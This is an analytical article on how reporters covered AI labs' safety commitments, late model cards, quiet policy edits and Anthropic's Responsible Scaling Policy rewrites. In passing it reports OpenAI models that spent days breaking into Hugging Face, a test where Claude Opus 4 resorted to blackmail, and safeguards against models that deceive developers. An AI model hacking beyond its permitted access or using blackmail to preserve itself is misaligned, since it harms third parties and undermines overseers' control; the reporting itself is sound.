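Farrow and Marantz reported in the New Yorker in April 2026 that Altman had assured board members at a December 2022 meeting that a safety panel had approved various features of the unreleased GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, asked for documentation and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features, one that let users fine-tune the model and another that deployed it as a personal assistant.

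This is evidence about what Altman told the board. It doesn't show that OpenAI launched the features without approval, because the panel could still have approved them before GPT-4 came out.

Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. As another board member, Tasha McCauley, left that meeting, an employee asked if she knew about "the breach". Altman had not mentioned the release during many hours of briefing. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine under his own name that it was "kind of completely ignored". The release has also come up in trial testimony.

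Retellings differ on who was at fault. thezvi attributes the test to someone at Microsoft. The Indian outlet Madhyamam went further in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, writing that OpenAI had advised against the test and that its leaders did not know about it at the time. Those details would shift most of the blame to Microsoft, but they go beyond the New Yorker's passage on India and need better support. The narrower complaint against Altman is that the board, which oversaw the company, heard about the release from an employee in passing.

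Farrow and Marantz had written evidence of a similar incident in 2023. According to memos by Ilya Sutskever, Altman told Murati that GPT-4 Turbo did not need safety approval and cited Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer. When Murati checked with Kwon on Slack, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". The message is stronger evidence than a memory of a conversation, although Sutskever collected it to make a case against Altman. An OpenAI representative called the matter "not a big deal".

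The New Yorker noted that none of these lapses caused a security crisis. The 2022 incidents came before the labs' public promises to the White House, so they are evidence of how OpenAI and Microsoft treated their own review process, not of a broken public commitment.

### Google's 22 days

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it the most capable model yet, but published no model card. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, ran the story almost immediately under the headline *Google breaks its promises*. The headline of Fortune's 9 April article, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), more carefully called the missing card an "apparent violation" of promises Google had made to the White House, the G7 and the Seoul summit. "Apparent" was the right word, because none of the passages quoted in the article contains a deadline.

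Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A day later Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's product lead, told TechCrunch that the model had no report because the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google aimed to collect feedback from a limited release and publish a model card when the model went into full production. But Google had already opened the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, as TIME later pointed out.

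Google released the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted a governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available and report separately on dangerous capabilities. On 28 April it added 17 pages on specific evaluations. The evaluations found "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

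In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), the signatories wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timeline, and to name the outside testers and say when they had access to the model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its testers included Britain's AI Security Institute.

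When TIME asked about that reply, Google said it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release, so the institute had no chance to find a problem before hundreds of millions of people could use the model. Google also named three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, that it had not identified in its reports. At Seoul, Google had promised to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk. It gave TIME this part of the explanation five months after the model's launch.

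PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* concludes that the late report violated the "spirit" of one commitment. That description is fair because a safety report is most useful to people deciding whether to rely on a new model, and they had to decide without it.

Soon afterwards, Google said in its *Gemini 2.5* announcement that it was taking extra time for safety evaluations of Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode.

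### Models with no card of their own

OpenAI had been just as late with Deep Research, a research tool released in February 2025. It published the system card 22 days after the launch and said it had tested the tool rigorously. Other releases had no system card.

| Model | Released | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2025 | 22 days later | It had done the testing |
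| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 days later | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None planned | Not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by late August, TIME reported | None reported |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Only for GPT-5.4 Thinking | None stated explicitly for this model |

OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model "is not a frontier model", a spokesperson told TechCrunch in *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). The company's reasoning models scored higher on many benchmarks. In May, OpenAI added that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with the model, according to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. This is a decent defence under the White House text, which covers only models that advance the frontier. But that text leaves a gap, because a model can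 be easier to misuse without being more capable. SplxAI, a company that tests AI for weaknesses, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse, CyberScoop reported. SplxAI sells such tests, so its result needs independent confirmation.

A researcher accidentally spent $6,000 running a biology test on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version, saw surprisingly high scores, and found no system card to compare them with. GPT-5.4 Pro had no card either. The resulting post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, soon needed a correction. Readers pointed out that the Pro versions had lacked their own cards since o3-pro, and that they are probably the Thinking models with extra software that makes several attempts and picks the best. If so, testing the underlying model covers both.

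The weakness of that argument is that several attempts can succeed where one fails. OpenAI has acknowledged this. It ran biological tests on the Pro version of GPT-5 because the underlying model was close to the High threshold and extra computing could raise its scores. According to the post, GPT-5.4 Pro was highly unlikely to pose catastrophic risks, but no published tests could be found to confirm this.

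### Disputes over testing and safeguards in 2026

More recent stories have focused on what OpenAI did with its test results rather than whether it ran the tests. In February 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity risk, without safeguards meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them. Critics thought OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required these safeguards. OpenAI said the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one had not shown it could.

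That defence became harder to use in July, when OpenAI's models spent days breaking into Hugging Face. Several experts said in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) that the models seemed to have reached the framework's "Critical" level. OpenAI had said that at this level it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating but promised a technical report. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought the models met the threshold on a plain reading. He also thought this could be disputed, because the threshold mentions flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the ones used in the attack qualified.

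Fortune (2026) reported that in September OpenAI gave its next model, GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical rating for cybersecurity. That doesn't establish what rating the July models should have received.

In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of Astra's launch page and found that the published test results had changed. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% a few hours later, and 4.2% again the next day. OpenAI said it was correcting the figures to give its best estimates, and some of the changes helped its rival Anthropic. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" of the hallucination test, not even how many items it contained. Readers therefore had little means of telling which figure to believe.

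## How do reporters discover that a lab has quietly changed a policy?

Reporters check labs' policies for changes by comparing archived copies, which is also how Forlini caught the changing scores on Astra's launch page. This evidence is unusually strong because anyone with both copies can repeat the comparison without trusting an unnamed source. But it proves only that the wording changed, not why the company changed it or whether the company then behaved differently.

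A company makes a quiet edit when it changes a published policy without announcing that specific change. This includes cases where the company announces that it has updated a page but leaves out the change that matters.

### How to compare two versions of a policy

The reporter first needs a copy of the old text. Web archives save dated copies of public pages, and Neowin found Google's former promise about weapons in a copy from 22 February 2024 (*Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry*). Bloomberg used screenshots for the same story, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025). Readers can look up an archived copy themselves, but they must trust the outlet that a screenshot is genuine.

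Reporters then compare the versions line by line, using software that marks every deletion and addition in seconds. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, loaded the statement from each of nine years of OpenAI's tax forms into git, a program for tracking changes to code. The comparison is easy to read when a company has changed one sentence, but much harder when it has rewritten the whole page, because most of the differences are trivial and the reporter has to find the one that matters.

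The reporter then dates the change, which must have happened between the last copy with the old wording and the first copy with the new. Neowin's copy of Google's page was almost a year old, which left a long gap. The Washington Post story *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) narrowed the gap to five days by showing that Google still listed the pledges on 30 January 2025.

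Knowing when a policy changed helps the reporter look for an announcement. Some companies keep a changelog, a dated list of edits, at the bottom of a policy, and others publish a blog post. These notices are worth saving too, since a company can edit them as easily as the policy itself.

Finally, the reporter asks the company what it changed and why. The answer may provide evidence of motive that the text can't. The reporter may also learn that the company moved the missing words to another page, or that it still stands by them.

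### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. Two days later, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI had removed the words "military and warfare". According to Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, the change had mostly escaped notice until then. The Intercept had already covered the ban in 2023, when it reported that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce it.

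The ban on weapons survived the rewrite, as a comparison with the current policy also shows:

| In force | Military uses | Weapons | OpenAI's note on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 10 January 2024 | Banned | Development banned | |
| From 10 January 2024 | Not mentioned | Development and use banned | The policy is "clearer", with more guidance on particular services |
| From 20 November 2026 | National security uses need OpenAI's approval | Development, procurement and use banned, but OpenAI may exempt approved partners from some rules | Mentions the national security principles and the approval requirement |

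The notes come from the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). The Independent quoted a slightly different notice in 2024, in which OpenAI called the policy "more readable", so the company either posted two notices or later reworded one. Neither version mentions the military. The Intercept and The Independent both called the change "unannounced", but OpenAI did announce the rewrite, just not the change to the ban.

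OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others". That is a reasonable way to write rules for millions of users, but it doesn't explain very well why OpenAI deleted "military and warfare", which was already short and plain. Without that phrase, readers had to guess whether an army could use ChatGPT for its paperwork. When The Intercept asked whether the new rule covered all military use, Felix declined to say.

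Felix said more in a later email, writing that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and that the new policy would provide "the ability to have these discussions". This is much better evidence of motive than the edit, because the explanation comes from the company. The story's first readers probably didn't see it. On 16 January The Intercept added a statement about military uses that OpenAI had sent after publication, and that statement seems to be Felix's email.

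The Intercept also asked outside experts to compare the two versions. Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University, thought the switch from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left OpenAI room to support military operations, as long as it did not help develop weapons in the narrow sense.

Later events have supported her reading. In October 2024, OpenAI (2024) still prohibited using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons, and described national security work that included cyber defence. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that in December it agreed to work on anti-drone systems with the defence contractor Anduril. By early 2026 it was part of a team competing to build voice-controlled drone swarms for the Pentagon. OpenAI's models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions, and the company said this was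 within its usage policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Any of this work would have been very hard to reconcile with the old ban on "military and warfare".

Albergotti's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI put ChatGPT on a Pentagon platform for "all lawful uses" in February 2026, after months of worrying whether its employees would accept the deal. Later that month, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified networks. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it set three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. But the published contract language bars the models from independently directing weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI argued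 that other safeguards closed this gap, including running the models only in the cloud and keeping its own cleared staff involved.

This shows that the deletion removed a real obstacle, which The Intercept could not establish at the time, when it wrote that the consequences were unclear. The evidence does not prove that OpenAI had these contracts in mind in January 2024.

A written ban is also poor evidence that nobody is doing what it prohibits. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* relays a Wired report in which unnamed sources said the Pentagon experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft in 2023, while the ban was in force. Microsoft confirmed that it offered the models to the US government that year under its own terms, but didn't say when the Pentagon got access.

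A reporter with a leaked or released contract first has to establish that anyone agreed to it, which isn't necessary for a policy the company has published on its website. The Intercept ran into this problem in September 2026 with an unpublished Pentagon contract text, obtained through a public records lawsuit, that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that rarely turn down a request. According to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI said the text was a draft and that it had rejected the phrase. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft, but neither side produced the final version.

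### Google's pledges on weapons and surveillance

Google changed its policy more openly. Its 2018 AI Principles, which followed an outcry over a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, had a section on applications the company would not pursue. In the copy that Neowin found, these included weapons, anything else whose main purpose or use was to injure people or directly help injure them, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the section on 4 February 2025, and Bloomberg, the Washington Post and Wired all reported the removal within about a day.

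Google published a blog post about the update the same day. Pillai pointed out in *Talk Is Easy* (2025) that it also put a notice of the update above the original 2018 announcement. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred the agency to the blog post, which did not mention the dropped promises, according to The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025). In the post, Google argued that democracies should lead in AI development, which hints at a reason for taking on defence work, but readers had to infer that the company had given up its ban.

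Google announced an update to its AI principles but not the removal of its promise to limit military use, so two outlets could reasonably describe the same event in opposite ways. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, said in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) that Google had "announced" an overhaul, while TRT World's headline was *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025).

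Outlets also disagreed about the cause. Fortune ran AFP's story as *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) and added "just weeks into the Trump presidency" to the headline. Pillai thought the reason was "obviously commercial". Either or both could be right, but comparing two versions of a web page can't settle it. Google's later explanation, in *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026), doesn't help much either. It says the company updated the principles to reflect its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks".

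The wording of Google's policy is enough to show that the company withdrew a commitment. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) explains that Google had promised not to build technologies whose purpose contravened human rights principles, then replaced that commitment with a promise of due diligence to "align" with those principles. Google was later among the companies that agreed to put their models on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). Even that agreement might not have broken the old pledge on weapons, since injuring people is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose model.

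### Anthropic's missing web page

In early 2025 the Midas Project, one of the groups that monitor AI labs' websites for edits, noticed that Anthropic had removed its 2023 commitments to the White House from its site. Anthropic appears not to have announced the removal. Jack Clark, a co-founder, responded that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

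Going by Clark's answer, Anthropic quietly edited its website without withdrawing a commitment. Anthropic made its promises to the government, so deleting its own copy could not cancel them. The headline is accurate about the website, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had dropped the commitments. It also singles out bias and discrimination, although the White House list covered much else.

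The removal still made it a little harder to hold Anthropic to its word, because customers and reporters look for a company's promises on its website. Anthropic again has a page for its promises, *Voluntary commitments*, which links its safety practices to pledges such as those it made at Seoul.

### "Safely" in OpenAI's tax forms

American charities describe their mission each year in a public tax form. In its forms for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit described its mission as building AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its form for 2024, dated 17 November 2025, it described the mission only as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

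Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, came across the change while reading the form and brought it to wide attention in early 2026 with *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, credits him with noticing it first, though Ebrahim wrote that a few specialised outlets had already covered it.

Gioino's Fortune article contradicts its own list of OpenAI's mission statements twice. It says that every earlier filing included the word "safely," but OpenAI added the word only in 2022. The earlier statements did mention "safe" AI technology, so the article's larger point about safety stands. The article also says the mission changed six times, but the list has six versions, which makes five changes.

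The bigger problem is that OpenAI had already used almost the same sentence in its Charter, a public statement of principles that The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered in April 2018. In the Charter, a promise to try to build "safe and beneficial" AI immediately follows that sentence. OpenAI (2019) repeated the mission when it set up its for-profit arm. Anyone who compared only the tax forms would think OpenAI had rewritten its mission during its 2025 restructuring, when it had actually brought the form into line with what it had told the public for years.

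Gioino writes that OpenAI addressed the changes when it announced the restructuring, and quotes the company as saying that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". But the line comes from a post by OpenAI (2024) about plans for its corporate structure, published almost a year before the company signed the new form. It refers to the rewording in 2019 and doesn't mention the tax form. The phrase "safely benefits humanity" also still appears elsewhere in the 2024 form, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, in a passage about the nonprofit's work.

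Ebrahim argues that it will be difficult to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention it. The wording matters because, as Willison notes, the tax authority can use the statement to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission, and because the restructuring agreement requires the for-profit company's board to consider only the mission when it deals with safety and security. Ebrahim also sees the deletion as a signal that OpenAI now puts profits ahead of safety, but the history of the wording makes that harder to accept on this evidence alone.

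### When "quietly" is fair

It is fair to say a company changed a policy "quietly" when it dropped a rule and its notices left that out. OpenAI has announced other changes clearly. In November 2022 it stated in its changelog that developers no longer had to register their applications, and in October 2026 it listed its approval requirement for national security uses a month before the rule took effect. By comparison, its January 2024 note about a "clearer" policy poorly described an edit that ended a ban on military use.

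The word "quietly" frames a story as one about secrecy, even when the reporter hasn't shown any. It hardly fits Google's change, because the company gave reporters a blog post that day. It would also mean little for a tax form, since charities don't normally announce what they write in one. Reporters face the same choice of wording when a lab revises its safety framework. They can instead state what the company left out, as in "OpenAI removed its ban on military uses and did not mention this in its changelog", which is longer but which readers can check.

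## How was the rewriting of the labs' safety frameworks covered?

Anthropic keeps old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on its website and lists changes as it makes them. Reporters can therefore easily find the edits, but they have to read long technical documents quickly and correctly. In the best-known story about such a rewrite, an exclusive published on 24 February 2026, TIME correctly reported that Anthropic was dropping the RSP's central pledge. But the old pledge had exceptions, part of it survives, and Anthropic had already loosened the policy in steps that drew much less attention.

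### The promise to pause

In the first RSP, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's rules for handling dangerous germs. The models of the time were at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to cause a catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Each level required stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay a release whenever it could build more powerful models faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place.

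Anthropic would test for warning signs every three months and each time a model's effective compute (a measure that counts better training methods as well as more chips) grew fourfold. If a test set off a warning before the safeguards were ready, the company would stop training and study the risk. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford to stop.

Even then, the promise was not absolute, since Anthropic could amend the policy with its board's approval. It also said it might loosen the rules substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing toward imminent catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments. It did not list ordinary competition as a reason to loosen them. In a footnote about measuring risk, Anthropic excluded other companies' models from the baseline, because the danger from their models would not make the same danger acceptable in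 its own.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, keeping the promise to pause but making the tests less frequent and less rigid. On its page of RSP updates, Anthropic (2026) still lists four ways it fell short of the first version, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. These lapses were small, but the evidence for them is strong because the company reported them itself.

By version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a broader exception, in a footnote on page 13. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It reasoned that its models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The exception covered ordinary rivals as well as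 rogue states, and Anthropic no longer had to consult a government before using it.

| RSP version | If safeguards are not ready | How rivals affect the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No effect, short of an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Use interim measures; if those fail, withdraw the model. Train nothing as capable until security is adequate | Anthropic may lower its requirements if a rival crosses a threshold without safeguards |
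| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Anthropic will delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all close rivals can show that they are safe |

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had made a similar change a month before version 2.2. Its first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, scored models' risk from low to critical in hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that score was high or lower.

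OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework kept only two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI could release a High model if safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. The old scores also took safeguards into account, so this was a smaller change than it seems. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and left it to other policies.

A new clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, judge that the change to its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge it publicly. Those conditions make the clause narrower than it sounds in a headline, though OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

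TechCrunch led its story with the clause about rivals, and Fortune led with persuasion. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI testing lead, spotted something less obvious. He pointed out that OpenAI had stopped generally requiring tests of fine-tuned models, and that its list of changes left this out. A reporter following up the Financial Times' story about those tests, then only days old, would have needed to know that the company had just weakened the commitment in question. (The revised framework is also the one that critics accused OpenAI of breaching with GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026.)

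### The week before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, with ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It had changed the definition of those safeguards eight days earlier.

The change concerned theft of the model's weights by Anthropic's own staff. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly, skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic defined as anyone who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. The standard therefore no longer covered the employees best placed to steal a model. It still listed "internal employees" among the threats it covered, and the exclusion appeared in a footnote.

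Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered its standard at the last minute to meet it. "Quietly" is only half fair, because Anthropic disclosed the change in the policy's changelog and on its website, where it called the revision minor. But few people read a changelog in the week before a big launch, and general news stories about Claude Opus 4 mostly covered the model's abilities, its new safeguards and a test in which it resorted to blackmail.

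Anthropic's reason was that the models did not yet warrant protection against such insiders. In its view, the main danger at this level was that many people would get help with chemical or biological weapons, and they were more likely to get it by tricking the model into answering than by stealing the model.

A later account from inside Anthropic gives the critics some support. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who worked on the policy, recalled that staff had disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought that even technical employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. His account doesn't disprove the official reason, but it suggests that at least one version of the old standard could not be met by the time of the launch.

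In the same weeks, specialist writers raised a second complaint, about a commitment Anthropic had dropped. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4, including the tests for it, before training any ASL-3 model. The changelog in version 2.2 records that Anthropic gave up this commitment in March 2025 because dangerous capabilities did not fall neatly into levels. The summary of the March update on Anthropic's website mentions a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds but not the dropped one, so a reporter who read only the summary would have missed the withdrawal.

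How much of its original promise Anthropic had left undone is debatable. By May 2025 it had done part of what it promised by describing the biological and research abilities that would require protection beyond ASL-3. It had not specified the ASL-4 safeguards, and said only that it would do so before training or deploying a model that needed them.

### What version 3.0 dropped

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are stricter. For example, developers of AI that could greatly speed up AI research should make a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following these recommendations on its own.

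The lab retained two promises to delay. If it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon do the same, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival at that level can already make such an argument, it will delay until it matches their safety. A third promise, to copy a rival's better safeguard if the burden is small enough, does not require it to delay.

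These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The old policy would have required Anthropic to pause in that case unless it used its exception. The new one does not, and Anthropic wrote that such a race looked likely enough to prepare for. "Highly capable" is also a high bar, since the model would have to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic did not promise to pause for models that only help people make weapons, although it committed to maintaining or improving its existing ASL-3 protections.

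In return, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it will grade itself on. It calls these goals public targets, "not hard commitments". Every three to six months it must also publish a Risk Report explaining how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead. If its argument depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must approve the report. Outside experts must review a report when it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important information.

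Outsiders can check some of this. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a goal, due by January 2027, of finding ways around the company's own safeguards better than outside hackers could. It reports that the company met the goal in October 2026, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

### How news outlets summarised the change

TIME based its exclusive about Anthropic's safety pledge on interviews with company officials and a copy of the new policy. *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), a page on the wiki Issuepedia, preserves the story's headline and opening. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

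The word "drops" in TIME's headline is fair for Anthropic's general promise to pause, but less accurate for the promise as a whole, because Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The headline also describes a withdrawn commitment, not an unmet one, since Anthropic had not continued past a point where the old rule required it to stop.

Semafor described the old policy as a "binary trigger" under which Anthropic would stop training once a model reached a threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI was safe. That makes the old rule sound stricter than it was, because Version 2.2 required safeguards that kept risk to acceptable levels, not certainty, and allowed interim measures before any pause. Semafor's short account also left out the exception for rivals, so readers could not tell that the company already had a way around the pledge.

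Another news headline, preserved in the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Loosens Safety Pledge to Compete With Its AI Peers*, describes the change more accurately, since "loosens" allows for the parts that survived. But "to compete" presents the motive as a fact. In the story, Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-director, described the old pledge as a promise to stop building AI tools if their capabilities outstripped the company's ability to control them. Her description is close to the 2023 wording, but by 2025 it needed a qualification.

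Readers could learn more about the pause from TIME than from Anthropic's own announcement. Anthropic's (2026) blog post described separating the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry and never used the word "pause". Anthropic had itemised earlier revisions in the policy's changelog, but it described this one as a "comprehensive rewrite" and referred readers to the post. Yet Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from implied commitments to pause its biggest change. Anthropic did explain in the policy's introduction that it would no longer promise to keep risk low regardless of what others did, so it wasn't hiding the change, but readers were more likely to see it in TIME.

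Karnofsky also defended Anthropic by writing that the policy had always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The 2023 text only partly supports this. Its emergency clause was about a reckless "bad actor" and an imminent catastrophe, a much more extreme situation than a rival having looser rules. He acknowledged that the policy had made it easy to think Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

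### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' replies

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no company could put the strictest safeguards in place alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

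Karnofsky added a reason that deserved more coverage. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to meet the security requirements by then without a pause that might last for years. Everyone involved knew that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were still below it, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

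This is a serious argument for the change, because a company that is punished for finding danger has a reason not to find any. It is also a reason to re-examine the company's earlier findings. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that crossing it was becoming difficult to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

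Some critics asked why Anthropic did not keep the promise and use its exception if the time came. Karnofsky replied that using the exception would teach other companies that they could scrap commitments as soon as these became inconvenient, and that nobody would be alarmed anyway. The critics' argument is stronger for anyone trying to hold the company to account, because using the exception would have required Anthropic to admit publicly, on a date reporters could point to, that AI, including its own, had become dangerous. Under the new policy, a similar admission may appear in a Risk Report many dozens of pages long.

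The other common worry is that rivals will follow. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomed the Roadmap and Risk Reports but noted that they still relied largely on the company's own reporting. It feared that other labs would use the update as an excuse to weaken their commitments without offering enough in exchange. On balance, GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. Karnofsky believes that no leading lab would pause alone for long because of such a policy. If he is right, the old pledge was worth less than most of the coverage assumed, and Anthropic let people overvalue it for more than two years.

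### Did the Pentagon cause it?

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety framework on the day that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to demand that the military be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic was refusing to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. CNN's headline mentioned this dispute alongside the policy change, so a reader could easily conclude that the company had given way on safety under government pressure.

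The evidence is mostly against that. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, arguing that the old policy was badly designed. He had an interest in presenting the rewrite as principled, but the documents fit his account. The archived Roadmap goal on testing safeguards is dated 19 February, so at least part of the package was ready before the meeting.

The change also gave the Pentagon nothing it was asking for. The RSP deals with catastrophic risks, while the dispute was about what customers may do with Claude, which Anthropic covers in a separate usage policy. The Pentagon later made deals with other AI firms but not with Anthropic, which would be strange if the rewrite had been a concession.

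A weaker version of the claim is harder to dismiss. Anthropic did blame the political climate, which included the Pentagon, and the dispute may also have affected when the company published. Outlets could mention the two stories together if they told readers that the policies were different and that nobody had shown a link.

### After version 3.0

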